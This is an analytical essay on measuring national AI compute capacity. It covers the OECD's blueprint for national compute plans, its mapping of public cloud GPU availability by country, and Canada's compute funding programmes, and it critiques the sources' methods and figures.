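# The AI Wonk on AI compute: measuring national capacity, using it in policy, and counting its environmental cost

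## The OECD expert group and its blueprint for national compute plans

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that advises its member countries on economic policy. In 2020 it launched the AI Policy Observatory, a website with policy research, data and a database of national AI policies, as Digital Watch described in *OECD launches AI policy observatory and announces co-operation with EU*. The Observatory's blog, *The AI Wonk*, publishes research by guest contributors and members of the OECD's network of AI experts. According to a disclaimer on the blog, the opinions in posts are their authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries.

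Several posts concern AI compute, the specialised hardware and software that developers use to train and run AI models. The most important hardware is the accelerator, a chip that does the parallel arithmetic AI needs, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU) or Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Training builds a model from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests. One training run takes far more computation than one answer, but inference usually takes more in total because a developer trains a model only a few times and users may query it for years. Organisations that own no accelerators can rent them through the public cloud, in which commercial providers such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure offer computing on demand to any customer.

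### A task force and its three questions

Late in 2020 the OECD set up a task force to create a basic framework for measuring and comparing countries' AI computing supply. Keith Strier, a vice president of the chip maker NVIDIA, led it. Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic, was an early member and became a co-chair. Three UK officials (Sana Khareghani, Jennifer Tyldesley and Tamsin Heath) and Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the RIKEN computing centre in Japan, also became co-chairs at various times. The task force became the Expert Group on AI Compute and Climate, which the OECD now lists as the Expert Group on AI Compute.

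In January 2021 the founders explained their reasons to the technology news site VentureBeat, in *Why the OECD wants to calculate the AI compute needs*. Strier said that a head of government wants to know how much AI infrastructure the country has, how that compares with other countries, and whether it is enough. Clark compared compute to electricity and oil, and said that governments could hardly make policy on such resources if nobody measured them. Karine Perset, who ran the Observatory, said that some member countries were already making "large but not necessarily well-informed investments".

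The task force initially planned to count data centres and supercomputers that government agencies own, then state-owned national clouds. It would leave out military systems, devices such as phones and cars, and the public cloud. The plan had changed slightly by August of that year. In the concept note *OECD AI Compute Taskforce*, Strier (2021) still excluded phones and cars as impractical to measure, but he was undecided about the public cloud. Its services cross borders, which makes capacity hard to assign to a country, though the OECD could at least record how much governments relied on it.

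The OECD's contributor page for Keith Strier lists one blog post, a joint piece of November 2022 on AI computing and the environment. He made the case for national compute plans in the Atlantic Council's *Computing to win*, written with the economist Saurabh Mishra. They argue that the public cloud has made governments complacent, because ordinary computing is available like a utility and governments assume that AI compute will be too. The forty national AI plans they examined averaged 23,202 words, of which 269, or 1.2 percent, dealt with compute. They call this a blind spot and recommend that every government draw up a compute plan with sections on capacity, effectiveness and resilience.

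The word count shows that AI strategies neglected compute, but a government may have set out its plans for compute in a different document. South Korea, for example, announced a ten-year strategy for high-performance computing in May 2021. Mishra and Strier also describe the other 98.8 percent of the words as "vision", although by their own account the plans deal with data, algorithms and education too.

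### What counts as AI compute, and why it is hard to count

Strier's three questions and the three section headings reappear in the OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023). Celine Caira of the OECD led the drafting, and Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI contributed. The expert group supplied the definition, the framework and the questions. It drew on eight meetings, a survey, and interviews with more than 25 experts for the definition.

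The group defines AI compute as "one or more stacks of hardware and software" that support specialised AI work efficiently. A stack consists of layers of processors, memory, storage, networking and the software that ties them together. "Efficiently" refers to time and energy, but the group sets no threshold. Its definition covers anything from a data-science laptop to the largest cloud data centre, so it doesn't clearly separate AI compute from ordinary computing. One large cloud provider, which asked the OECD not to name it, estimated that about 40 percent of its business customers' spending on AI computing went to platforms with ordinary processors and no accelerators.

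The OECD defines national AI compute capacity as the totality of resources that can support AI development and use towards national policy goals. This definition does not require the hardware to be in the country. Yet the OECD also worries at length about "domestic" capacity, and it leaves governments to decide whether compute counts as domestic when a foreign company owns it or when it is located abroad. A small country whose researchers and firms rent all their accelerators from a neighbour's data centres would have plenty of capacity if compute abroad counts, and none if it does not.

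The OECD acknowledges that nobody has defined an all-encompassing unit of AI compute. Benchmarks rate single systems under strict conditions and do not add up to a national figure. Rankings can also depend on the measure used. In November 2022, China had the most machines on the TOP500 list of supercomputers, but the United States had four times China's total performance. The OECD also confuses speed with amount of work when it reports that the compute used to train modern systems has grown by hundreds of thousands of times since 2012. It gives the unit as floating-point operations *per second*, which measures a machine's speed, whereas a training run takes a certain number of operations. A slower machine with enough memory can in principle do the same run as a fast one, but it takes longer. Comparing a country's compute capacity with its needs therefore requires a deadline, because capacity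 is a speed and need is an amount of work.

Much hardware also alternates between AI and other work. Google put machine learning at less than 15 percent of its energy use in 2019–21. The unnamed cloud provider estimated that AI accounted for 7–10 percent of its business customers' spending on computing infrastructure, with 3–4.5 percent for training and 4–4.5 percent for inference, though these parts add up to 9 percent at most. Both figures predate the chatbot boom and are no guide to the present. Better figures are hard to get because a handful of companies dominate the market and some regard national figures as trade secrets. Workers are also hard to count because the international classification of occupations does not separate specialists in AI compute from other software and hardware workers.

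### The compute divide and the survey

The OECD's main worry behind its blueprint is a compute divide, meaning unequal access to AI compute. The divide can be between countries, typically advanced and emerging economies, or within one country, above all between companies and universities.

To show the divide within countries, the OECD uses a dataset of landmark machine-learning systems, in which industry accounts for a growing share of large training runs. The trend is probably real, but the dataset's compilers inflated industry's share by crediting it with every system whose authors came from both industry and academia. The divide between countries is easier to see. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, finds that more than 150 countries have no AI computing hub and that almost no hubs are in Africa or South America.

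The expert group also ran an online survey in March and April 2022 for people with some knowledge of AI compute, and 118 responded. The OECD calls their responses "complete" in the body of the blueprint but "partially or fully" complete in the annex. The annex must be right, since fewer than 80 people answered several of the main questions. Of the respondents, 37 percent worked in the private sector, 30 percent in academia and 20 percent in government. Nearly two thirds belonged to organisations with more than 250 people.

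The group asked respondents whether their organisation measured how much AI compute it had. Of the 78 who answered, 27 percent said yes, 22 percent said they used some metrics but not regularly, 31 percent said no, and 20 percent did not know. Of the 77 who answered a question about whether they had trouble getting enough compute, 52 percent said yes and 30 percent said no. Cost was the most common barrier, at 44 percent, compared with 20 percent for expertise and 13 percent for availability. But 108 people answered the question about barriers, so at least 31 of them named a barrier, or ticked "I don't know", without having said whether they had trouble getting compute.

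The OECD calls these results preliminary, and they support only modest conclusions. The respondents were self-selected, and the 52 percent who reported trouble are only about forty people. Asia supplied about six respondents and Africa about two, too few to infer anything about the divide between countries. The most important limitation is that the group asked organisations about their own machines, and a university's failure to count its GPUs shows little about what its government knows. The answers do suggest that a national count built on organisations' own records would have large gaps. And if cost is the main barrier, a country could add a lot of hardware without helping the people who cannot pay for it.

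### What a national plan should contain

A government should decide what it wants compute for before it counts its compute. The OECD distinguishes scaling up, buying a few large systems to train the biggest models, from scaling out, buying many smaller ones for students, researchers and workforce training. Thailand and Indonesia have scaled out, with small clusters in universities. An emerging economy with few data centres might start by working out how to use compute from the global market, while a rich country with large data centres might ask whether its local businesses have access to them.

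The plan itself has three dimensions. Under them the expert group lists close to sixty questions, of which these are the main ones:

| Dimension | Part | What the government has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Current supply | How much compute exists, how much of it suits AI, who provides it, and does capacity abroad count? |
| | Current demand | Who needs compute, for which applications, and for training or for inference? |
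| | Future supply and demand | What advances do technologists expect, and which new sectors will need compute? |
| | Monitoring | What share of the systems will soon be obsolete, and what share is cheap to upgrade? |
| Effectiveness | People | Are there enough people who can run these systems, and how do their skills differ from AI skills in general? |
| | Policy | Do laws burden users and providers? Would subsidised laptops for researchers and students help? |
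| | Innovation | Who pays for research into compute, and does training keep pace with it? |
| | Access | Whom do prices and usage rights shut out? |
| Resilience | Security and sovereignty | How much compute falls under national law, who owns it, and would supplies survive a global shock? |
| | Sustainability | How much energy and water does it take, and can the grid carry more? |

Effectiveness is the most useful of the three dimensions, I would guess, for a finance ministry about to sign a large order.

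Effectiveness covers why a country might own excellent machines and get little out of them, for example because nobody has the skills to configure them or because the people who need them cannot afford time on them. Resilience covers things a count of chips would miss, including cyberattacks, semiconductor shortages and the environmental effects that the OECD examined in a separate 2022 report.

This is a sensible checklist, but it offers little method, because the group had been unable to answer several of the questions itself. For example, governments are to ask how to measure cloud compute when access crosses jurisdictions, a problem Strier had raised in his concept note. The annex does propose indicators, such as the utilisation rate of computing clusters, the hourly price of rented compute and the number of times a national AI plan mentions compute. The OECD admits that much of the data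 behind them may not be public.

It closes the analysis with six gaps:

1. National AI policies need to take compute capacity into account, where at present they deal with general-purpose computing.
2. Countries and regions need to collect more data, to common standards.
3. Policy makers need to know how much compute AI systems demand, particularly for inference, since most existing data concerns training.
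4. Statisticians need to separate AI compute from general-purpose compute.
5. Workers need access to the relevant skills and training.
6. Somebody needs to map the supply chains, so that governments can prepare for bottlenecks.

### Did no country have data or a plan?

The OECD states the blueprint's central claim more strongly in some places than in others. In the abstract on its web page for the report, it says that "no country today has data on, or a targeted plan for," its AI compute capacity. In the takeaways on the same page, and in the June 2023 version of the report, the claim is that no country has *sufficient* data. Later in the report, the claim is weaker still, that "few" national AI plans have targeted initiatives for assessing compute capacity and needs.

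The claim is too strong without the word "sufficient". Canada had launched an assessment of its digital research infrastructure needs in 2020, and the United Kingdom began a review of compute in 2022; the OECD cites both. The United States was preparing a National AI Research Resource to provide computing power and datasets, which was clearly a targeted plan, though for researchers and not the whole economy. The OECD describes initiatives in more than a dozen countries but does not test any of them against a standard of sufficiency. Still, the claim about sufficient data is plausible, because no agreed unit or definition existed. Clifford Lynch, who directed the Coalition for Networked Information, an American association of libraries and universities, wrote in a notice of *A Blueprint for Building National Compute Capacity for Artificial Intelligence* that it was the first thinking he had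 seen on national AI compute planning as distinct from research supercomputing in general.

By 2026 the part about plans is out of date. Governments now pursue "sovereign AI", and according to Lawfare, acquiring computing infrastructure is one of their two main strategies for it. Chatham House finds that distrust of American cloud providers is pushing middle powers towards domestic compute. AI strategies no longer omit compute, though not every purchase amounts to a plan in the blueprint's sense, which would match supply to a measured need.

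The part about data largely stands. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access* tracked clusters of one accelerator, NVIDIA's A100, but only at an aggregate global level. The OECD's own follow-up, *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), used public information to sort economies by the AI compute in their cloud regions. The OECD's first systematic measurement therefore covered the public cloud, which the task force had originally meant to leave out. It does not cover government supercomputers or companies' private data centres, and it does not measure demand, so it still cannot be used to calculate whether a country has enough compute, which was Strier's third question. On the OECD's blog, *The geography of AI compute* presents the work as a foundation for more comprehensive measures.

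### A chip seller in the chair

Keith Strier, who co-chaired the group that urged governments to plan their compute, was then a vice president at NVIDIA, which sells accelerators that those governments may well buy. The OECD's *Keith Strier*, a biography for an event, describes him as responsible for NVIDIA's "commercial business and strategic partnerships" with foreign governments. When the task force began, *Computation as a National Resource*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, raised the concern that governments like to improve their standard metrics and that companies selling processing power gain by encouraging them to. The item still welcomes the prospect if it gets researchers more resources. Strier has since moved to AMD, another chip maker.

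By February 2023 the OECD listed 61 co-chairs, members and observers in the group, with 25 from national delegations, 16 from business, 12 from academia and civil society, and eight from the OECD's own staff and consultants. This mix dilutes NVIDIA's influence, though less than the totals suggest, because eight of the 16 business members worked for NVIDIA, Intel, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo or Atos, all of which sell chips, servers or cloud computing. The blueprint also needed approval from the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, where member governments sit. The committee approved it on 23 December 2022, giving it backing that no post on The AI Wonk has.

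The text does not read much like a sales pitch either. It sets no spending target, recommends laptops and rented cloud capacity as legitimate choices, and warns that hardware without skilled people goes to waste. If a seller's outlook influenced it anywhere, it was in the premise that sufficient compute is "critical to capturing AI's full economic potential." The OECD offers no comparison of countries with more and less compute to support this. Perset had told VentureBeat in 2021 that economists could look for correlations between compute and other economic indicators once a single metric existed. There was still no such metric when the committee gave its approval, so the delegates could not check the premise. None of the nearly sixty questions addresses whether the money would do more good if spent on something other than compute.

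## Mapping where public cloud compute is located

On 29 October 2025 the OECD published its follow-up to the blueprint, a working paper by Lehdonvirta and colleagues on how to sort economies by their public cloud compute. Three of the five authors, Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Jay Hawkins, had already tried the method in an academic study, and Celine Caira and Lucia Russo joined them for the OECD paper. The AI Wonk post *The geography of AI compute* presents the paper. The paper records which kinds of AI chip the cloud providers offer in each country but not how many chips there are, which limits what a government can learn from the results.

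### Why the OECD counts the public cloud

Besides the public cloud providers, two kinds of organisation run AI chips on a large scale. Governments pay for computing centres, mainly for scientists and the military. Companies such as Meta build private clusters, mostly for their own use.

The OECD counts only the public cloud. Small firms, universities and public agencies can all use it, and much of generative AI runs on it. Cloud providers have to tell customers what they can rent and where, so the public cloud is also far easier to observe than private clusters, whose owners don't have to disclose anything.

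Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024) probably chose to map public cloud compute mainly because it is easy to observe, but this leaves out other kinds of compute. In the pilot study in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, they found one cloud region in Finland and none of the GPUs they were looking for, so Finland falls among the countries with no public cloud AI compute. Yet Finland is home to LUMI, a supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs that European governments run jointly. A Finnish minister who looked only at the cloud count would badly underestimate the compute that Finnish researchers can use.

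Owners of private clusters can also open them to cloud customers once their own demand has fallen. The country's count of public cloud compute might then rise even though no one has installed new chips.

According to the OECD, the location of compute matters even though customers can rent it from abroad, because nearby machines respond faster, data centres bring investment and some jobs, and a government has legal power over what is on its territory. Response speed matters mostly for inference. A voice assistant becomes annoying if each answer has to cross an ocean, but a developer can send a training run to another continent and lose very little.

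### The 2023 pilot

The post's only results come from the pilot, which covered six providers: Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The full method covers nine, which together account for more than 70 percent of global public cloud spending. According to OODA Loop's *From Cloud to Country*, the other three are the European firms OVHcloud, Hetzner and Exoscale. OODA Loop also reports the pilot's findings as if they described 2025, although the data are from October 2023.

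A provider divides its service into cloud regions, each a group of linked data centres in one area, and a customer has to choose a region before renting anything. The researchers used this in four steps:

1. They listed every region of the six providers from the providers' websites and customer interfaces.
2. For each region they noted which of five NVIDIA chips customers could rent. These were the V100 (launched in 2017), the A100 (2020), the H100 (2023), and the A800 and H800, which NVIDIA designed to get around American restrictions on exports to China.
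3. They assigned each region to a country and added up.
4. They classed each country by its best chip. An A100 or H100 anywhere in the country made it suitable for developing AI, meaning training. A country with nothing better than V100s was suitable mainly for deployment, meaning inference.

They found 187 regions in 39 economies, with 101 of the regions in OECD countries. By coincidence, 101 is also the number of regions worldwide that offered any of the GPUs. The two sets are different, and only 52 regions belong to both. The country figures sort the OECD's 38 members as follows:

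| What the member hosted in October 2023 | Number | Members |
|---|---|---|
| A100s or H100s, suited to training | 13 | Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Israel, Italy, Japan, Korea, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom, United States |
| V100s only, suited to deployment | 4 | Chile, Mexico, Switzerland, Turkey |
| Cloud regions with none of these GPUs | 5 | Belgium, Finland, Norway, Poland, Spain |
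| No region of the six providers | 16 | All others |

Israel and Italy are in the top row because each had one region with A100s. The United States, in the same row, had 18.

China had the most regions with GPUs, 27 to the United States' 22, and together they had nearly half the world's total. The United States' share was higher for better chips. It had 22 percent of the regions with any of the GPUs, 38 percent of those with A100s and 89 percent of those with H100s, or eight of nine. The other H100 region was in the Netherlands. China had none, but as TIME pointed out, this only means that cloud companies say they have no H100s there. Smuggled chips would more likely end up in private clusters, since a cloud provider that openly advertised them would risk its business with NVIDIA.

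Two choices in the pilot affect how countries are classified. The researchers left out Google's TPUs for logistical reasons, although they accept that these are probably a significant fraction of all AI compute. They also set the threshold for training chips between the V100 and the A100. The V100 was NVIDIA's flagship until 2020, so this threshold reflects what developers wanted to train in 2023 and will need to rise as models grow.

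### Why the newest chips were in so few places

American export controls explain why China had mostly V100s, but not why Brazil or Switzerland did. To find other explanations, the researchers interviewed ten experts, three of whom worked for large cloud providers.

One explanation is that new chips take time to spread. NVIDIA is an American company with its best distribution networks at home, so American data centres get the chips first and the rest of the world catches up later. The other explanation is that an early lead sustains itself. The first large group of firms training big models was in the United States, so providers put their strongest machines there. Training clusters work best when they are large, and customers elsewhere could send their work to them at little cost, so providers had no reason to build copies in other countries. Inference has to be closer to users, which would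 explain why the older V100s were spread more evenly.

If chips spread slowly, their distribution should even out across countries without government help. If the early lead sustains itself, a country that wants training compute at home may need to pay for it or have customers who cannot send their data abroad. Japan, France and the United Kingdom each had as many regions with A100s as with V100s. The researchers suggest this may be because of local AI developers and limits on sending data to the United States.

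A later census gives some evidence that compute is spreading slowly. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) applied the method to nine providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it counted 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, in 33 countries. Of these countries, 24 had compute for training, up from 17 in the pilot.

The comparison is unreliable, though. The number of accelerator regions in the European Union rose from 11 to 27, but the newer census includes three European providers that the pilot had left out. The number fell in South America, where Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with V100s in 2023, but only Brazil was left by the 2025 census. A country with a single region can disappear from the count when one provider changes what it sells, or when researchers change which chips they count.

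### From regions to availability zones

The OECD has since replaced people reading web pages with a program that collects the data for its Observatory website. On a regular schedule, the program queries each provider's application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to order machines. It retrieves the provider's locations, the types of machine offered in each, and the chips inside them.

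The program now counts availability zones, which are subdivisions of a region, each of which may contain one or more data centres. The OECD then sorts chips into four tiers. Fine-tuning, which appears in the table, means training a finished model a little further on a smaller set of data.

| Tier | What the chips can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training, fine-tuning and inference | NVIDIA A40, A100, H100 and B300; AWS Trainium |
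| 2 | Fine-tuning and inference | NVIDIA V100, A10 and L4 |
| 3 | Inference | NVIDIA T4; AWS Inferentia |
| 4 | No AI work | NVIDIA P100 and M60 |

The OECD assigns each zone the tier of its best chip and puts zones with no GPU in a fifth category. For each country, it divides the number of zones in a tier by the total number of zones to get the country's share in that tier. It also counts the zones that offer each chip model.

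This improves on the pilot. The list of chips is much longer and includes TPUs, AMD's chips and Amazon's own. Anyone with an account can repeat the queries, and the OECD can update the figures without having people go through the providers' websites again.

The tiers are broad, however. A zone qualifies for Tier 1 with either an A40, which dates from 2020 and has 48 gigabytes of memory, or a B300, which dates from 2025 and has 288. The two chips aren't interchangeable for training a large model. The list also has at least one error, since the TPU v3 appears in both Tier 1 and Tier 2.

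The providers have changed too. The dataset covers seven: Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Exoscale. Huawei, Hetzner and OVHcloud, which were among the nine, are missing, so the figures probably understate what customers can rent in China, Germany and France. The OECD intends to add Huawei, Oracle and CoreWeave, an American company that mainly rents out GPUs. Some countries' zone counts will then rise because the dataset will include zones that had already existed for years. The OECD advises caution when comparing versions of the data.

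### What a share of zones can hide

Suppose country A has three availability zones, all in Tier 1, and country B has twenty, of which ten are in Tier 1 and ten have no GPUs. The share of zones in Tier 1 is 100 percent for A and 50 percent for B. If each Tier 1 zone has 500 top-tier chips in A and 5,000 in B, then B has 50,000 of these chips, more than thirty times A's 1,500, even though its Tier 1 share is half of A's.

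The share can also mislead when the number of zones changes. If B opens another zone for ordinary computing, its share falls to 48 percent, although it has lost nothing. If A closes two of its three zones, its share stays at 100 percent.

Comparing the number of top-tier zones, three against ten, at least ranks the countries correctly here. But zones vary in size, and each provider decides how to divide a region. A provider that spreads 3,000 chips over three zones adds three to the national zone count, while a competitor with 3,000 chips in one zone adds one.

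These problems matter more once the figures go into a ranking. The OECD intended the data for its index of national AI capabilities, and published *The OECD.AI Index* in February (OECD, 2026). A composite index that included shares of zones would place A above B.

The OECD acknowledges in the post that the method shows whether a type of chip is available in a place and "not the quantity", and defends the choice on grounds of reliability, transparency and cost. Providers do not publish how many chips they have in each zone. In the pilot, Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their ten experts for numbers, but none was willing or able to give any. The experts generally agreed that American regions probably had more chips of any given type than regions elsewhere. The researchers conclude that counting quantity would probably strengthen the pattern they had found.

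This is a good defence of the method as a first step. An open count of something simple is more useful than a guess at something better, provided readers know which they are looking at. It is a weaker defence of using the results to "benchmark domestic infrastructure", as the post suggests governments do. If a zone has no accelerators, the quantity there is known to be zero for that provider, but a Tier 1 zone could have a few chips or a hundred thousand. The method is therefore better at identifying countries with no public cloud accelerators than at comparing those that have some.

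GPUs counted as available in a region may still be scarce. The experts said that some regions have so few GPUs that only a limited number of customers can use them, or that training a model above a certain size would take unreasonably long. A hospital that is not allowed to send its data abroad would learn from the OECD's figures that suitable chips are on sale in its country, but it would still have to ask the provider whether it could get enough of them.

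### Counting the chips themselves

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has tried to measure how much compute exists. Its earlier dataset, *GPU clusters*, lists more than 500 public and private clusters and supercomputers. Epoch estimated that the dataset covered only 10–20 percent of the world's cluster performance as of March 2025, because owners report so unevenly. It now recommends a newer dataset on large data centres instead.

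*Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes the newer dataset, for which Epoch AI studies individual sites, partly with satellite images. Epoch estimates each site's computing performance from the type of chip and trends in efficiency, then converts this to H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100. This is a rough version of the common unit that the blueprint found missing. It can be used to add up performance across different chips, but peak performance leaves out memory and the connections between chips, which also determine what a cluster can do.

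Counting cloud zones can miss large increases in compute. Epoch puts Colossus 2, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, fourteen times the 100,000 at the leading site in mid-2024. A cloud zone that grew by the same factor would stay in Tier 1.

The United States shows how much a country's share of cloud regions can differ from its share of compute. In the 2025 census it had 26 of the 132 regions with accelerators, or about 20 percent. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) puts almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters on American soil as of May 2025. Epoch's summary of its cluster data, reposted by Human Progress, gives the United States about 75 percent. These two figures are close enough that they may come from the same data, and they include private clusters, which the census leaves out. Even so, someone who took the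 share of regions for a share of compute would underestimate the American position by a factor of nearly four.

Epoch's numbers are estimates, and outsiders cannot check them as easily as a provider's list of chips. In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch estimates that its data centre dataset covered 26 percent of global AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The dataset concentrates on the largest sites, so it probably has little on countries with several modest data centres and no giant one. The OECD's method may still be the better source for Switzerland or Chile. Epoch's numbers also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

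The OECD plans to add estimates of energy consumption and data centre capacity to its figures. These would give some idea of scale, but data centres also run ordinary websites and databases, so the OECD would still need to know what share of their power goes to AI. Governments can find this out more easily than researchers because they can require operators to report it. Norway already requires data centre operators to register and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads.

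## Compute as a policy lever: the case of Canada

In April 2024 the Canadian government announced C$2 billion for AI compute. The same week, *The AI Wonk* published *Canada's plans to bridge the AI compute gap*, a post by Graham Dobbs, an economist at the Dais, a think tank at Toronto Metropolitan University. The post uses the blueprint's headings of capacity, effectiveness and resilience to describe Canada. It condenses *Can Canada Compute?* (2024), a report that Dobbs and Jake Hirsch-Allen had published a month earlier. Hirsch-Allen also worked for LinkedIn, whose owner, Microsoft, could benefit from cloud subsidies; the report discloses the job and says the views are not the company's.

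They argue that Canada has the AI researchers but lacks the computing power. In 2017 it became the first country with a national AI strategy, yet the strategy set aside only C$40 million of its C$573 million for compute.

### Canada's score on the TOP500

Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen measured capacity using the TOP500, a list of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers published every June and November. Owners enter a machine by running LINPACK, a program that solves a huge system of linear equations, and submitting the speed. The list gives speeds in petaflops, each equal to a million billion arithmetic operations per second.

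For each G7 country, they added up the speeds on the November 2023 list, then divided each total by Canada's. The United States had 3,725.85 petaflops to Canada's 41.21, or 90.4 times as much. It also had 8.56 times the people and 11.90 times the gross domestic product (GDP). Adjusted for these differences, the United States had 10.6 times Canada's performance per head (90.4 / 8.56) and 7.6 times its performance relative to GDP (90.4 / 11.90).

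| Country | Listed petaflops | Multiple of Canada's total | Multiple per head | Multiple relative to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,725.85 | 90.4 | 10.6 | 7.6 |
| Japan | 669.83 | 16.3 | 5.1 (published as 7.6) | 8.5 |
| Italy | 351.76 | 8.5 | 5.6 | 8.9 |
| Germany | 256.27 | 6.2 | 2.9 (published as 1.9) | 3.1 |
| France | 173.23 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| United Kingdom | 81.71 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
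| Canada | 41.21 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two corrections are needed because the published table evidently swaps the population ratios for Japan and Germany. It lists Japan at 2.15 times Canada's population and Germany at 3.21 times, but Japan has about 125 million people and Germany about 84 million.

Canada comes last in every column, with or without the corrections, but the gap to the next country is small. About six more petaflops would have brought Canada level with the United Kingdom per head, roughly the capacity of Narval, the fastest Canadian university machine, which had 5.89.

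### What the list leaves out

LINPACK was designed for scientific computing and uses 64-bit numbers. Developers mostly train AI models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which accelerators process many times faster. The score therefore underrates machines full of GPUs for AI work and overrates those without any. By Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen's count, only three of the five Canadian university systems on the list had the hardware for effective AI work. These must be Narval, Béluga and the GPU half of a machine called Cedar, which together had 11.5 petaflops, or 28 percent of the national total. Half of the total belonged to Shared Services Canada, the federal government's IT department.

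A single machine can also change a country's rank. Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna, scored about 239 petaflops on the November 2023 list, two thirds of Italy's total. Without it, Italy would have had 113 petaflops and ranked below both Germany and France. Leonardo belongs to the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), through which European states buy supercomputers together. Researchers in other member countries, including Germany, can apply for time on it, so some of the capacity counted as Italy's is available to them.

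The most serious problem is that entry is voluntary and most cloud providers and AI companies don't enter. Some do, and companies owned 31 percent of the American performance on the list. One Microsoft cluster, Eagle, was nearly 14 times as fast as all Canada's entries combined. But the seven Canadian entries with a reported power draw used only 5.2 megawatts in total. By 2026 the Boston Consulting Group put Canada's AI data centre capacity at 300 megawatts, according to *Canadian tech sees promise in federal government's 500-MW sovereign AI compute pledge* (Scott, 2026), an article on the technology news site BetaKit. Growth since 2023 explains some of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of nearly sixty.

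In the cloud count of October 2023, Canada was among the OECD members with chips suited to training. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen write that Canadian companies have to use cloud services outside the country, but they also list Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres in Toronto, Montréal, Québec City and Calgary. They give stronger evidence that price is an obstacle.

They also express the gap as training time. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3,640 petaflop-days to train, which is the work a one-petaflop machine would do in 3,640 days. They estimate that all Canada's listed machines together would need 100 days, although dividing 3,640 by their combined 41.21 petaflops gives about 88. The example understates the gap, because GPT-3 was four years old by then and the leading developers had moved on to far larger models.

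The TOP500 figures are decent evidence that Canada's public research machines were weak for a G7 country, but poor evidence of how much compute was available to Canadian companies, because those companies were renting it from providers that are mostly missing from the list.

### Build, subsidise or share

Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen offer the government three options:

| Option | Estimated cost | Advantage | Main risks |
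|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidise cloud computing, or buy it in bulk for Canadian users | Hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Quickest | More dependence on American providers; Canada may be too small to get a good discount; the government may buy more than users need |
| Buy machines and cloud services jointly with partner countries | No estimate | More bargaining power, and faster than building at home | Complicated contracts; systems that don't work together; alliances may close to new members |
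| Build supercomputers in Canada | C$400 million or more for 123 petaflops | Most control over who uses the machines and for what | Highest cost; three to five years; chip shortages |

Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen describe the C$400 million as the cost of tripling Canada's capacity by adding 123 petaflops, but adding 123 to the existing 41 would quadruple it, and tripling it would require adding only 82. They also cite Yoshua Bengio, one of Canada's best-known AI researchers, who put the cost of adequate infrastructure at about C$1 billion.

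They point out that a government could combine the options by subsidising cloud use and joining partners while it builds. They firmly advise against a Canadian chip factory, which they consider a waste of federal money.

They could not estimate demand. They call the total demand from Canadian firms "currently unknown" and name underused capacity as a major risk of large purchases. The blueprint tells governments to match supply to need, but its first detailed application to a country on the blog covers only supply. They rely on a comparison with the G7 instead, but the fact that Canada trails Italy does not show how much compute Canadians would use. Their suggestion to start with a subsidy for cloud use and treat the uptake as a measure of demand is practical.

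### What Canada has done since 2024

The ministry in charge, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked users what they needed. It held roundtables from June to September 2024 and received more than 1,000 submissions, which it summarised in its *What We Heard Report* (2024). In the online survey, 45 percent of AI firms and developers named high cost as a barrier, compared with 25 percent of researchers. The researchers' most common complaint was limited supply, at 43 percent. Researchers wait in a queue to use public machines free of charge, while companies pay to rent from the big cloud providers.

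The programmes follow this division fairly closely. ISED's *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy* originally allocated up to C$700 million of the C$2 billion to commercial data centres, up to C$1 billion to public supercomputing and up to C$300 million to an AI Compute Access Fund, which helps smaller companies pay for compute.

The fund has since grown to C$1 billion. Under its latest terms, reported on 26 November in *Feds will now pay 80 percent of costs* (Riehl, 2026), companies with fewer than 500 employees can claim up to 50 percent of their cloud costs, or up to 80 percent if the provider is Canadian-owned. The higher rate used to be 67 percent.

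This is a strong incentive. A company pays C$500,000 of a C$1 million bill from an American provider. It would pay the same if a Canadian-owned provider charged C$2.5 million for the same service, because the government would cover the other C$2 million. At the old rate, the break-even price was about C$1.5 million. Competition between Canadian providers may keep prices well below C$2.5 million, but customers now have much less reason to negotiate.

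By late November the fund had committed just over C$118 million to 89 companies. Riehl writes that demand far exceeded the original C$300 million, which partly answers Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen's question, though the offer was half-price. The delays have come from the government. The first call for proposals closed in July 2025, but ISED did not announce the first 44 recipients until May 2026 and another 45 until November. Dobbs and Hirsch-Allen had warned that eligibility rules and processing times could matter more than the amount of money.

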